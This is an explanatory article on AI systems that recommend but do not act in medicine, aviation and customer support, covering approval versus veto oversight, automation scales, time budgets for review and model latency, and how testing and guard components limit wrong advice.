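# AI systems that recommend but do not act: timing and oversight in medicine, aviation and help desks

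## What a recommendation-only system is

A recommendation-only system, also called an advisory system, is an AI system whose output has no effect until a person acts on it. The output may be a possible diagnosis, a likely cause for a warning light or a draft answer to a complaint, which a person can use, change or ignore. Other AI systems act by themselves, for example by braking a car, sending a message or paying out money. This difference affects how quickly the system has to answer and what the people around it must do to keep it safe.

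A patient arrives at an emergency department with a sudden, severe headache. The doctor enters the symptoms, blood pressure and scan report, and the system returns a differential diagnosis, which is a list of conditions that could explain the findings, with the most likely at the top. The system does nothing more. The doctor compares the list with the examination findings and decides whether to treat the patient or order another test, and a nurse gives any drug the doctor prescribes.

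A cockpit warning shows low oil pressure in one engine. A recommendation-only system reads the other engine sensors and ranks a broken pressure sensor as the most likely fault and a real loss of oil as the second, but it takes no action. The pilots check the oil temperature and quantity, decide which explanation they believe, and either leave the engine running or shut it down. If they are wrong, they may lose an engine they could have saved or shut down a healthy one.

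At a help desk, a customer complains about a double charge. The system reads the message and the order history and drafts a reply that promises a refund. The support agent can send the draft, rewrite it or delete it. The company isn't committed to anything until the agent sends a reply, and by then the system has finished its work.

In medicine, aviation and help desks, a recommendation-only system takes in data and produces a recommendation. A person then decides what to do, and any action and its result depend on that decision.

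Advice can still do harm when nobody follows it, because it influences the person who acts. If a list of possible diagnoses leaves out the right one, the doctor may never think of it. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar hospital case, in which software marks suspect regions on a head scan and gives a probability of bleeding. The risks it names include missed findings, delayed diagnosis and unnecessary treatment.

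A system acts autonomously when it produces an effect without a person first approving that particular act. Suppose the help desk's software pays refunds under 20 euros as soon as a complaint comes in. Each refund is an autonomous action even if a manager switched the feature on in January, because the manager approved only the policy.

### Approval and veto

People can control a system's actions in two basic ways. Under *approval before effect*, often called "human in the loop", no action takes effect until a person approves it. Under *supervision with a veto*, or "human on the loop", the system acts and a person can stop or reverse its actions.

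In *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, Baum and Laux (2026) argue that the difference between being in the loop and on the loop depends on the person's causal role, not on how close they are to the machine. A person is in the loop if the process cannot deliver an effective output without their contribution. A person is on the loop if the process delivers its output by default but they can prevent, change or override it. Baum and Laux compare approval, in the first case, to a gate and the veto, in the second, to a switch.

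Approval and veto differ in what happens when the reviewer doesn't respond. If a help-desk agent is at lunch, a refund that needs the agent's approval waits, but a refund that the agent has ten minutes to block goes out when the time is up. A slow or distracted reviewer therefore causes a delay under approval and an unchecked action under a veto. The two differ in kind, and closer watching doesn't turn a veto into an approval, because the system would still act if the reviewer didn't respond.

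A required sign-off remains a gate even when it becomes routine, but it may be worthless. In Baum and Laux's view, a person who clicks "approve" on everything without judging any of it is a necessary part of the process but provides no oversight. They think a well-prepared supervisor with a veto can protect people better, and they reserve the term "human oversight" for that supervising role. Ordinary usage covers both roles. Under either usage, they are right that you can tell from the gate's position who has to agree, but not how carefully that person checks.

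One person can hold several of these roles at once. For example, a car might ask the driver to confirm each lane change, pick its own route unless the driver overrides it, and brake by itself in an emergency. The driver is a gate for lane changes and a switch for the route, but neither for emergency braking, which happens too fast for anyone to step in, although somebody may be able to adjust the braking thresholds beforehand. It therefore makes sense to ask whether a human is in the loop only for a particular decision, not for the car as a whole.

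Timing also determines whether a supervisor can stop an output or, once it has been released, only change what the system does next time. *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work* (Faas, Dargasz and colleagues, 2026) followed eight tutors for three months as they reviewed an AI learning assistant's conversations with 159 students on a statistics course. Each tutor reviewed at least five conversations a week, after the students had read the answers, and wrote feedback on the assistant's behaviour. The lecturer used this feedback only once to update the assistant, and the tutors stayed unsure whether their comments made any difference. Eight tutors is a small group, but no reviewer who sees answers only after students have read them can stop those answers from reaching students.

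### Scales of automation

Engineers usually describe these arrangements as levels on a scale. Sheridan and Verplank (1978), in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, set out ten levels of automation while studying how people remotely control undersea vehicles and their mechanical arms. Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000) later restated the list in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*. At level 1 the human does everything. At level 2 the computer offers a full set of alternatives, and by level 4 it suggests just one. At level 5 it carries out its suggestion if the human approves. At level 6 it gives the human a limited time to object before it goes ahead. Human control decreases further over the remaining levels, until there is none at level 10.

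At level 5 of this scale, the system acts only if a person approves, while at level 6 it acts unless a person vetoes the action in time. Baum and Laux criticise the scale for treating this change as just another increment. The criticism seems right, at least for anyone who wants to use the scale to plan oversight, because moving from level 5 to level 6 changes what happens when nobody is paying attention, whereas moving from level 3 to level 4 only shortens a list of options.

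Parasuraman and colleagues also divided the work into four stages, and a designer can automate each of them to a different degree:

- acquiring information, which means sensing and recording the input
- analysing it, which includes drawing inferences from it
- choosing among the possible decisions
- carrying out the choice

This describes advisory systems better than a single number does. The hospital and cockpit software does a great deal of analysis but leaves the choice and the action to people. The help-desk software goes a stage further by proposing a choice, as when it drafts a reply that promises a refund, but it doesn't carry out that choice either.

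The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA, 2026), in a paper for a conference of aviation authorities, describes four levels of system based on the relationship between the system and its user. Level 0 systems automatically gather and analyze information, with no direct interaction with a user and no link to a decision. Level 1 systems assist a person. Level 2 systems decide or act automatically under human oversight, and Level 3 systems operate with little or no human intervention during operation. A concept paper that EASA published in March 2024 divides Levels 1 to 3 further and states how much authority the user keeps, where authority means the ability to make decisions without the other party's approval.

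| Level | What the AI system does | User's authority |
|---|---|---|
| 1A | Helps the user acquire and analyse information | Full |
| 1B | Helps the user choose between courses of action | Full |
| 2A | Acts automatically under the user's direction; the user can check every decision and intervene in every action | Full |
| 2B | Makes some decisions and takes some actions in relative independence; the user can intervene in every action | Partial |
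| 3A | Decides and acts; the user can override it where safety requires, after an alert | Limited |
| 3B | Decides and acts with no user involved | Not applicable |

Guidance for Level 3, the top of the scale, where the user may be far away or absent, is still in draft. In June, EASA (2026) invited comments on a proposed new issue of the concept paper that explores this level.

EASA wrote the scale for aviation, but it fits medicine and help desks well enough, and all three systems belong at Level 1. A system that only lists possible faults or diagnoses helps with analysis, so it is at Level 1A. If it also recommends an action, such as "shut down the engine" or "order a second scan", it is at 1B, because it helps the user choose what to do. The draft reply is also at 1B. It closely resembles one of EASA's examples, in which the system proposes a radio frequency and the user accepts or amends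 it. The agent's "send" button does not change this, because ordinary mail software delivers the message and the classification covers only the parts of a system that use machine learning.

The boundary between Levels 1B and 2A is less clear. EASA places two different kinds of system at Level 2A. One decides by itself, at the last moment before landing, whether to land or climb away, and the pilot has a veto. The other sets the aircraft up for landing after the pilot gives approval. Level 2A therefore includes both gates and switches, because EASA classifies systems by who carries out the action, while Baum and Laux classify them by whether anything can happen without the person's agreement. EASA's concept paper is also not fully consistent about where Level 1 ends. According to a note, a Level 1 system may sometimes carry out actions automatically, although the text just before it reserves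 action at that level for the user.

EASA's rule for doubtful cases is to assume the higher level. A system with several functions also takes the level of its highest one. By that rule, help-desk software that drafts a thousand replies for approval but sends one kind of reply by itself is no longer a Level 1 system. This is sensible, because a mistake in a reply that nobody approves reaches the customer directly.

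### Why advice might get easier treatment

The usual argument for less strict requirements on advisory systems is that a person stands between the output and its effect, so advice can be slower and people can oversee it differently. A controller that holds an aircraft's wings level has to respond almost at once, since nobody comes between its output and the control surfaces. A doctor who will spend five minutes on a list of diagnoses barely notices whether the list took two seconds or twenty. And if somebody reads every recommendation before acting on it, they can still reject a wrong one.

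EASA holds that an AI tool that an aviation organisation uses in its own work may need no formal qualification if somebody fully and independently verifies its outputs. If people rely on the outputs in safety-related work without such a check, the tool should be qualified at a level that matches the risk.

The same split appears in heating, ventilation and air conditioning. In *Large Language Models for HVAC Operations in Building Energy Systems*, Neubauer, Hong and colleagues (2026) reviewed 66 studies of language models, the kind of AI that works with text, in this field. They rated none of the applications ready for industry. They thought several uses with a human in the loop deserved trials soon, including support for operators that draws on equipment documents, but they left autonomous operation at the research stage. Only four of the 66 studies had reached a pilot, and none reported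 sustained use in a working building. The review is good evidence that specialists are willing to try AI advice before AI control, but it doesn't show whether operators would catch bad advice.

The argument depends on two assumptions, and the words "a person stands between" tend to hide both of them.

Human approval works as a check only if the person has time to review the recommendation. A doctor with five minutes does, but the crew of an aircraft close to the ground may not, and neither may a support agent with forty customers waiting. Gaube and colleagues treat time for reviewing AI outputs as part of the design of oversight, which an organisation has to provide. Without that time, the agent still approves the recommendation but does not check it.

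The other is that the person is able to check. Gaube and colleagues break the ability to intervene into two parts: understanding enough to see that something is wrong, and having enough control to do something about it. An advisory system easily provides the control, since the person can decline to act. Understanding is much harder to achieve. The pilots in the example can check the ranked faults against the oil temperature, but they would have nothing to check them against if the only evidence on board were the pressure reading the system had already used. Long use of a system can also weaken the ability to check. Baum and Laux describe an intensive-care clinician who has worked with a warning system for so long that the clinician has adopted its way of assessing risk, and applies it even when overruling the system. Automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine's wrong advice or to miss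 what it failed to flag, adds to the problem, so a reviewer with plenty of time can still approve the wrong thing. EASA says that simply placing a human in the loop "is not enough".

People may lack the time to check a system's advice or an independent way to judge it. These problems can occur separately, and the remedies differ. A pilot who would take a minute to spot an error but has only ten seconds needs the advice sooner or a simpler decision. A faster computer would not help a junior doctor who has all afternoon but no independent way to judge the advice. That doctor needs another test or a senior colleague.

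## How much time a recommendation may take

Delay does the most harm in automatic control. To keep the wings level, an autopilot repeatedly measures the bank angle and moves the control surfaces to correct it. A late correction responds to a tilt that has already shrunk or reversed, so it may push the aircraft the wrong way. The error is then bigger, and if the next correction is just as late, it makes the error bigger still. Engineers call a control loop unstable when its swings grow like this.

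For a motion that repeats regularly, they express the lateness as *phase lag*, the part of a cycle by which the correction trails the motion. A full cycle is 360 degrees, so:

phase lag in degrees = 360 × frequency in cycles per second × delay in seconds

If the aircraft rocks once a second, a frequency of 1 hertz (Hz), a delay of 0.1 seconds adds a lag of 360 × 1 × 0.1 = 36 degrees. Designers often leave a margin of 30 to 60 degrees before a control loop becomes unstable, so this delay can use up most of it. At half a second the lag is 180 degrees, and each correction pushes in the same direction as the error it should cancel.

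At 1 Hz, a delay of 2 seconds gives a lag of 720 degrees, or two full cycles. The correction would be back in step with the rocking if gusts repeated regularly, but real gusts don't. The same delay produces a lag of 180 degrees at 0.25 Hz, where each roll takes four seconds. To keep the loop stable there, the designer has to make the controller respond weakly to anything that fast or faster, so it can't usefully correct rocking at 1 Hz.

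*A Tutorial on Autonomous Fault-Tolerant Control Using Knowledge-Grounded LLM Agents* (Vyas, Gill and colleagues, 2026) leaves a process plant's fast control loops to conventional controllers. A language model proposes slower changes after a fault, such as a new operating mode or a lower throughput. Tens of seconds are acceptable for some of these decisions. The paper notes that the process sets the time available, whatever model the plant uses.

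When a system offers a list of diagnoses or a draft reply, it makes no corrections and the person acts once or a few times, so the recommendation doesn't close a loop of this kind. But a pilot who follows a moving steering cue on a display does close the loop by hand, and a lag in the cue can make the aircraft swing much as a lag in the autopilot would. For most recommendations, delay causes other problems. The advice may arrive after its deadline, the data behind it may be out of date, and somebody has to wait.

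### The time budget

The *decision deadline* is the latest moment at which acting on the advice still does its job. Everything that has to happen first must fit into the time before it:

data collection + latency + machine checks + review time + carrying out the action ≤ time until the decision deadline

*Latency* is the time from when the system has its inputs to when its output appears. *Review time* is the time a person needs to read the recommendation, compare it with other evidence and decide. Any time left over is *slack*.

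Here are four invented cases with plausible numbers. A family doctor wants to explain a patient's long-lasting tiredness before an appointment next week. A hospital aims to treat a suspected stroke within an hour of arrival. An aircraft in cruise is slowly losing hydraulic fluid, and the crew has about 20 minutes to isolate the leak before the loss limits their options for landing. A customer in a live chat expects an answer within a minute.

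| | Non-urgent diagnosis | Suspected stroke | Slow hydraulic leak | Live support chat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data collection | 3 days | 25 min | 3 min | 2 s |
| Latency | 4 min | 1 min | 20 s | 6 s |
| Machine checks | 1 min | 1 min | 10 s | 1 s |
| Review time | 15 min | 10 min | 6 min | 35 s |
| Carrying out the action | 10 min | 13 min | 4 min | 2 s |
| **Total** | 3 days 30 min | 50 min | 13 min 30 s | 46 s |
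| **Decision deadline** | 7 days | 60 min | 20 min | 60 s |
| **Slack** | almost 4 days | 10 min | 6 min 30 s | 14 s |

In every column, the person's review takes longer than the computer's latency and machine checks combined. It takes three times as long for the diagnosis and twelve times as long for the leak. Review takes the most time in the cockpit and in the chat, but in the two medical cases the tests and scans take longer. In the stroke case, a computer twice as fast would save one minute of the 50.

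When time runs short, however, review is the easiest step to cut, because a doctor can read faster or simply agree, while a scan can't be hurried. Once there is no slack left, each extra second of latency either delays the action past the deadline or leaves less time for review.

A time budget based on averages will fail in the slow cases. Zhang (2026) points out in *Intelligence Under Time Constraints* that the mean time remaining before a deadline doesn't show how often a computed answer will be late. The measured delay also depends on when the clock starts. In *Late but Valuable*, Barazandeh, Lundell and Lugo-Martinez (2026) asked language models to judge samples in a simulated laboratory. Timed from when the request was sent, Claude Haiku 5.5, a small model from Anthropic, had a median latency of about 2 seconds with its reasoning switched on. But preparing the requests and spacing them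 out added a median of 4.6 seconds, and with a deadline of 2.1 seconds, that delay alone made at least 96.5% of the answers late. The spacing was partly a feature of the experiment, but a hospital also has software between the scanner and the model, and a supplier's figure for the model's speed doesn't include the time that software takes.

### How long current models take

Many language models now reason before they answer, writing out long reasoning that the user may never see. Users can often choose how much of this the model does. *GPT-6 Astra*, a page of measurements from the independent testing company Artificial Analysis, covers a model that OpenAI released in September 2026 and has since replaced with GPT-6.2 Astra. The page gives the wait before the first token (a word or part of a word) of the answer and a score that combines tests of knowledge, coding, science and office work.

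| Effort setting | Wait for first answer token | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 3.07 s | 43 |
| Medium | 5.91 s | 52 |
| High | 36.70 s | 55 |
| Extra high | 96.50 s | 55 |
| Maximum | 200.35 s | 57 |

Moving from low to medium effort takes less than three more seconds and raises the score by nine points. The next 31 seconds add three points, and the minute after that adds none. Maximum effort can lower the score slightly. In Artificial Analysis' *Claude Fable 5.1*, an Anthropic model scores 50 at the extra-high setting and 49 at maximum. These scores come from a mixed set of tests, so the curve for diagnosing headaches or engine faults could have a different shape.

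The newest models can take even longer. Artificial Analysis' *Claude Fable 5.2 (max)* ranks that model first for intelligence, with a score of 65, but reports that its first answer token takes 231.55 seconds, almost four minutes, to arrive. The model takes an average of 44.1 minutes to complete a test task, which can involve many steps, against a median of 12.9 minutes for comparable models. *Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (Franzen, 2026) reports that Anthropic also offers a fast mode, which produces tokens up to 2.5 times faster at double the price per token.

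Under the invented time budgets, the wait at GPT-6 Astra's maximum setting doesn't matter for the family doctor. The stroke team still has more than seven minutes to spare, and the pilots have about three and a half. In the chat, even the high setting is too slow. The wait for the first token plus about three seconds to write a short reply comes to 40 seconds, which brings the total to 80. To answer within a minute, the agent would have to cut the review from 35 seconds to 15.

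### How long people will wait

According to older research on computers, a response had to come within about 0.1 seconds to feel instant and within 1 second to leave a train of thought unbroken, and after about 10 seconds attention drifted. Tan, Messerschmidt and colleagues (2026), in *The Impact of Response Latency and Task Type on Human-LLM Interaction*, tested whether people who use a language model for office work are as impatient. They gave 240 online participants three tasks each, such as writing a slogan or advising a colleague, and delayed the start of every answer by 2, 9 or 20 seconds.

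The delay, which ranged from 2 to 20 seconds, had no detectable effect on how many prompts participants sent or how much text they copied. They rated the answers less thoughtful after 2 seconds (5.76 on a seven-point scale) than after 9 (6.09) or 20 (6.11), and they found the answers more useful after 9 seconds than after 2. Ratings of trust did not differ.

All the participants used the same model, so the longer wait hadn't improved the answers. Nearly a third of the 140 people who noticed a delay took it as a sign that the AI was thinking. That's convenient for anyone who wants to run a slower and better model, but it is a little worrying for oversight, because a reviewer may wrongly assume that a slow answer was prepared with more care.

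About 14% of the people who commented on the delay suspected a technical fault, mostly after the longest waits and on tasks where they wanted advice. Only five people, all of whom waited 9 seconds, described using the time, such as by rereading the instructions or planning the next question. An organisation therefore can't count on people to use a longer wait for checking.

The study doesn't establish how long a doctor or a support agent will wait. Its participants did low-stakes writing tasks for pay, with no customer involved, and the longest delay was a tenth of what the slowest settings now take. Their tolerance for delay also doesn't apply to direct control. Tan and colleagues cite earlier work in which dragging or scrolling needed a response within 200 milliseconds, and an experiment in which an extra half-second per action made people explore a dataset less thoroughly.

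### When more computing is worth the wait

A system can spend extra time on a longer chain of reasoning or on a separate check of its answer. Either is worth the wait as long as:

gain in accuracy × cost of an error > cost of the delay

Suppose a 60-second check raises accuracy from 90% to 95%, and each error causes a loss of 100 units, in money or harm. The check prevents five errors per hundred cases, which saves an average of 0.05 × 100 = 5 units per case. If delay causes a loss of 0.01 units a second, the total loss from delay is 0.6 units and the check is worthwhile. At 1 unit a second, the loss is 60 units, twelve times what the check saves. The break-even rate is 5 ÷ 60, or about 0.08 units a second.

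When a system only gives advice, the value of a check also depends on the person who reviews that advice. Suppose the reviewer would have caught 60% of the five errors that the check removes. Then only two would have done any damage, so the check is worth 2 units, and it is no longer worthwhile once each second of delay loses more than about 0.03 units. Extra computing is therefore less valuable with a good reviewer than with a hurried one, though fewer errors may also save the reviewer some work.

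The harm from delay rarely grows at a constant rate. For the family doctor, delay does almost no harm for days, then a lot if the results aren't ready for the appointment. During a stroke, brain tissue keeps dying, so every minute of delay does harm, even within the hospital's one-hour target. Slack measures whether the advice will arrive in time, but not whether it would have been more useful earlier.

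The "gain in accuracy" also has to be a net gain. Zhang notes that a check can turn right answers into wrong ones, and that the time it takes can cancel out its benefit. If a check corrects six answers in a hundred but makes one right answer wrong, the net gain is five correct answers per hundred.

Eric Horvitz's *Reasoning about Beliefs and Actions under Computational Resource Constraints* (1987) weighed the time spent on reasoning against the benefit of a better decision. Thomas Dean and Mark Boddy's *An Analysis of Time-Dependent Planning* (1988) introduced the term *anytime algorithm* for a procedure that can stop at any moment and return the best answer it has so far. If you know how the quality of its answers rises with time, you can work out when to stop it. Shlomo Zilberstein's *Using Anytime Algorithms in Intelligent Systems* (1996) drew this work together. Stuart Russell and Eric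 Wefald's *Principles of Metareasoning* (1991) tied the value of a computation to the decisions that follow from it. For example, there is no point in delaying a treatment to wait for a result that could not change it.

A reasoning model interrupted halfway may have no answer ready, so it is not necessarily an anytime algorithm. *Adaptive Stopping of Streamed Reasoning for Language Model Agents* (2026) describes StreamStop, in which a separate component reads the reasoning in chunks as it appears and estimates after each one whether to stop. The reading is quick enough to overlap with the reasoning, so waiting for the component took up a median of only 0.56% of the time to a decision. The component learns to stop the reasoning once the model would choose the same action as it would after reasoning in full. This saves time, but if the full reasoning would lead to a mistake, stopping early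 will usually lead to the same one.

*State of Thought Enables Endogenous Reasoning* (2026) gives a formal version of the rule. The model should stop when answering now is worth at least as much as taking one more step and then continuing in the best possible way, with the time spent counted against continuing. The rule looks beyond the next step because several steps together may improve the answer even when one alone does not. With GPT-6 Astra, someone who looked only one setting ahead would stop at high effort, since extra high scores no better, and would miss the two points gained at maximum. Whether two points justify another 164 seconds depends on the job. The paper also shows that if the value of another step differs from case to case, a fixed amount of reasoning does worse on average than a rule that responds to how the reasoning is going.

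### Hard cases take longest

The value of another step differs between cases, and models often need the most time on those where people need the most help. In one of their studies, Barazandeh and colleagues sorted 480 decisions by difficulty. The median response time of Claude Opus 5.5 with reasoning rose from 2.8 seconds on easy decisions to 7.8 on hard ones, and that of Claude Fable 5.1 rose from 1.3 to 10.2. Models that answered without reasoning stayed near 1 second but chose the best action in only 17 to 28% of the hard decisions, compared with 88% for Opus with reasoning.

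A deadline can therefore remove the best answers first. Suppose answers improve the outcome by 0.2 units on average and half of them arrive in time. It seems natural to multiply the two and expect a benefit of 0.1 per case. But if the quick answers are worth 0.05 each and the late ones 0.35, the benefit is only 0.025. When every answer is usable, the overestimate is:

share on time × share late × (average value of late answers − average value of on-time answers)

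In the example this is 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.075, exactly the difference between 0.1 and 0.025.

Barazandeh and colleagues found the same pattern when they ran 1,200 new decisions through Claude Haiku 5.5. Each decision concerned a sample that was either good or bad, and the system rejected the sample if the answer came late. With reasoning on and a deadline of 2.1 seconds, 45% of the answers arrived in time. The on-time answers were worth 0.051 on average, compared with 0.251 for the late ones. Even when the researchers compared similar cases, multiplying the on-time rate by the average value of an answer predicted about twice the benefit that the model delivered.

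The overestimate appeared again in a repeat with 300 new decisions, but it depends on what happens when an answer is late. When the researchers rescored the answers as if the system accepted late samples, the usual calculation understated the advantage of reasoning at some deadlines. These systems also acted by themselves, on artificial problems. When an advisory system answers late, a person can still do whatever they would have done without it, which may be much better than rejecting everything. Still, a hospital that tests a tool for average accuracy and average speed could miss that its best advice comes too late. The hospital should record for each case when the advice arrived and whether it would have changed the decision.

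The deadline also affects which model to buy. In the study of 480 decisions, Claude Sonnet 5.5 without extended reasoning delivered the most benefit when recommendations had to arrive within 2.1 seconds. With deadlines of 4 seconds or more, Opus with faster, more expensive output did best, and from 10 seconds the ordinary version of Opus was almost as good.

One option is to request a quick answer and a slow one together, and use the slow one if it arrives in time. Barazandeh and colleagues tried this on recorded answers and found that it beat the better single mode by a small margin, 0.0077 units per decision, at 1.78 times the cost of reasoning alone. A live test was inconclusive. *Real-Time Reasoning Agents in Evolving Environments* (Wen, Ye and colleagues, 2025) reports that a similar combination did better in fast video games as the time pressure grew. Neither experiment covers the possibility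 that a doctor who has read the quick answer may already have made up their mind when the better one arrives.

### Where delay matters after all

A system that advises can usually be slower than one that acts, but not when a warning is urgent. A collision warning may leave a pilot only seconds to respond. Some cockpit faults are nearly as urgent, while others can wait until landing. When there is too little time to review the advice properly, the person can only obey or ignore it. The system then needs to be almost as fast as one that acts and, because nobody can check its advice on the spot, almost as reliable. For this reason, the US Food and Drug Administration considers time pressure when it assesses whether clinicians can review software's advice for themselves.

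In a medical emergency, the timing of advice can matter as much as its quality. *To Recommend or Not to Recommend* (2025) reports an experiment in which AI information and recommendations made clinicians' diagnoses more accurate. But clinicians reach their decisions at different points, so no single moment for giving advice suits all of them. A system that waits for more data may give better advice, but only after the team has chosen its course.

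Advice also becomes outdated when the situation changes before anyone acts on it. In the hydraulic example, six and a half minutes pass between the last reading and the end of the pilots' review, and another four before they finish acting. If the fluid level falls by two percentage points a minute, it is by then 21 points below the reading on which the system based its advice. Wen and colleagues built their test environment because most methods for language models treat the world as static while the model reasons.

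A faster model helps only a little here, because people cause most of the delay. It helps more to show the data's timestamp beside the recommendation, have the pilot recheck the fluid level just before acting, and withdraw the advice if a reading it depends on has changed too much.

The system can also start before all the data arrive, though that work may be wasted or misleading. Zhang gives an invented example in which evidence arrives over four seconds and the answer is due half a second later. If the system receives the question at the start, it can keep a running count and finish in time. If the question comes only at the end, counting from that point takes too long. The system could index all the evidence as it arrives, which takes more computing but lets it answer any question on time. Or it could prepare for a predicted question, which takes less computing than a full index but misses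 the deadline whenever the prediction is wrong.

The stroke team has a similar choice. While the patient is in the scanner, the system can summarise the medical history and current drugs, which will be useful whatever the scan shows. A treatment plan that assumes a clot will be wrong if the scan shows a bleed. An early fact may also turn out to be false, for example because someone entered another patient's blood pressure. If the system recorded which conclusions depended on that reading, it can remove them. If it has already blended the reading into a summary, Zhang warns, deleting the number may leave its influence behind, and the safe remedy is to rebuild the summary from the remaining evidence. Rebuilding it uses up some of the time allowed for the recommendation.

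Slow cases can also delay other people's cases. Barazandeh and colleagues ran a small language model on one graphics processor and set a deadline of 45 seconds. When 8 requests arrived together, 79.2% of the reasoned answers were valid and on time, but with 56 requests the share fell to 1.4%. A technician watching only the processor's total output would have seen it triple, even though each answer came out at about half the speed. Answers without reasoning all met the deadline, although their average wait rose from 2.6 to 14.2 seconds. A burst of simultaneous requests is a harsh test, but a help desk might face something close to it on the morning of a service failure.

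Queues also form when chats arrive faster than an agent can handle them. An agent who spends 35 seconds on each draft can handle about 100 an hour, which is enough if 90 chats arrive in that hour. Ten more seconds per draft reduce the agent's capacity to 80, so the queue grows by ten customers an hour. The effect is the same whether the agent spends those ten seconds reading carefully or waiting for the model. If the agent can work on another chat in the meantime, the model's delay barely reduces the agent's capacity, although the customer still waits.

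## Testing the system and checking each recommendation by machine

In the invented time budgets, the doctor, the pilots and the support agent all have some spare time, and machine checks can use part of it. Whether a check is worth the time depends on how often the system is wrong and what share of its errors the check catches, so an organisation has to measure both.

### How far to trust the AI component

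In *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective*, Bloomfield and Rushby (2024) apply the methods of safety-critical engineering to AI. Engineers know how conventional flight software works, so they can show that it is almost free of faults, but they can't do this for a neural network, whose behaviour comes from training and whose inner workings are mostly opaque. Bloomfield and Rushby therefore trust the AI component as little as possible and rely on the parts around it, an approach they call the dependability perspective. Its main tool is the *guard*, a separate component that checks an output and can block or flag it.

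Safeguards are easiest to trust when they contain no AI. For example, an AI system may fly a drone while an ordinary navigation system checks the drone's position and takes over before it leaves the permitted airspace, however badly the AI flies. A help desk could use a short program that blocks any draft that promises a refund larger than the customer's payment.

A guard protects much less if it gets its information from the AI it is checking. When a self-driving car's perception software misses a pedestrian, a guard that uses the same software's output misses them too. Likewise, if an AI recommends shutting down an engine because of a broken oil pressure sensor, a guard that checks the same sensor will approve the shutdown.

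In a nuclear plant, a control system runs the plant, a limitation system steps in to keep it within safe limits, and a shutdown system stops the reactor if that fails. Only the shutdown system has to meet the full safety target, while the limitation system makes expensive emergency shutdowns rarer.

How rarely the whole arrangement may fail depends on the harm. Bloomfield and Rushby associate weak assurance with a failure rate of about one in a thousand, modest assurance with one in a million and strong assurance with one in a billion, which is roughly the hourly limit for catastrophic failures in airliners. With an advisory system, the failure that matters is a wrong recommendation that somebody follows:

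rate of wrong advice followed = share of advice that is wrong × share of those errors that the machine checks miss × share of the remaining errors that the person accepts

If 5% of recommendations are wrong, the machine checks miss 20% of those errors, and the reviewer accepts 30% of the errors the checks miss, then people follow wrong advice in 0.05 × 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.3% of cases. Testers have to measure the reviewer's acceptance rate on errors that got past the machine checks. Those errors are probably harder to spot than most, so a rate measured on ordinary errors would make the system look safer than it is.

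Many AI developers concentrate on the model itself, training and fine-tuning it carefully and building in restrictions. Bloomfield and Rushby call this the trustworthiness perspective. In a later position paper, *AI Assurance Needs a Systems Engineering Approach* (2025), they argue for "safe use of AI" rather than "safe AI".

The trustworthiness view has a good case too. A guard can enforce only written rules, and nobody can write rules that separate every good list of diagnoses from every poor one. Often only another AI model can judge such a list, so the organisation ends up trusting AI anyway. A better model also leaves fewer errors for the guards and the reviewer to catch, and models have improved a great deal since June 2025, when Bloomfield and Rushby last revised their report. They thought language models were approaching the limits of what greater size could achieve.

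Bloomfield and Rushby's answer concerns rare failures, and they use an example from the safety engineer Philip Koopman. One system has 100 serious faults, each causing a failure once in 100 million uses. Another has 100,000 faults, each causing a failure once in 100 billion uses. Both systems fail about once in a million uses. After a billion uses, the first system's developers have seen practically all of its faults and can fix them. The second system's developers have seen about 1% of its faults, and fixing those barely changes the failure rate.

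Higher average scores don't show which of these two systems a language model resembles. This hardly matters for a help desk that can tolerate one bad refund in a thousand, because a better model makes fewer errors and ordinary testing can confirm the improvement. It matters a lot for advice about shutting down an engine, because the failures to worry about are too rare to show up in any test the developer could practically run.

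### What testing before use can establish

Suppose a system fails at an unknown rate p, and testers try it on n cases that are independent of each other and representative of real use. The chance of seeing no failures is (1 − p)ⁿ. To find the highest failure rate that is still plausible after a clean run, set this chance to 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3 ÷ n

After n trials without a failure, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is about 3 ÷ n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. So 300 trials without a failure support a rate below 1%, and 3,000 support a rate below 0.1%. A single failure raises the 3 to about 4.7, so 300 trials with one failure support only a rate below 1.6%.

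A help desk with 500 complaints a day could collect 3,000 trials in six days, but someone would have to judge every draft. Demonstrating a rate of one in a billion would take about 3 billion trials. Bloomfield and Rushby point out that even a billion hours of testing is about 115,000 years, or more than a century with 1,000 copies running at once.

Airliners meet that standard because engineers examine the software's design as well as testing it. If that examination makes them 95% confident that the software has no faults, a period without failures supports a forecast of failure-free operation about ten times as long. A new aircraft type might need 100,000 failure-free hours in its first year, so 10,000 hours of testing would be enough, and experience in service then supports the forecast for later years. This argument depends on understanding the design well enough to have that initial confidence,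 which is hard for an AI component.

Bloomfield and Rushby say that typical AI benchmarks are not statistically valid tests, partly because their questions are not a random sample of real work. In *Safety and accuracy diverge across deployment conditions in clinical large language models* (2026), Wind, Nguyen and colleagues gave 34 models 200 multiple-choice questions on radiology. When the models had no reference material, 12% of their answers could have seriously harmed a patient. Fifteen of the questions accounted for at least a third of those errors. A hospital where such cases are more or less common than in the benchmark will therefore have a different error rate.

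The form of the question also matters. In *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, Chen (2026) removed the answer options from graduate-level science questions, and the share that every model got wrong rose to 12.7%. A doctor with a new patient has no list of four options that is sure to contain the right diagnosis.

Scoring can also go wrong. The program Chen first used to read the models' answers misjudged the accuracy of one verbose model, Llama 4 Maverick, by 26 percentage points. The training data may contain the test questions, in which case a high score partly reflects memorization.

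Benchmarks usually test a model by itself, but an organisation uses it with particular documents and instructions. In Wind and colleagues' results, the material given to the models explained 43% of the variation in accuracy, and the model family only 9%. The test should therefore cover the complete system. Even then, a perfect score on 200 representative cases is evidence only that the failure rate is below 1.5%. If the supplier replaces the model, the earlier results no longer apply to the system in use.

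### Checks on a single recommendation

Testing the system before use gives an estimate of how often it fails, but a doctor can't learn from that test whether today's recommendation is wrong. When there is time, the system can check each recommendation.

| Check | What goes in | What comes out | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeated sampling | The same question several times | The most common answer and how often it appeared | Computing for every extra answer |
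| Retrieval | The question and a collection of documents | An answer with passages the person can open | Search time and reading time |
| Rule checker or simulator | The recommendation and the facts of the case | A pass, a broken rule or a predicted result | Expert time to write the rules or build the simulator |
| Withholding | An answer and a confidence score | The answer, or a notice that there is none | Cases the person has to handle without advice |
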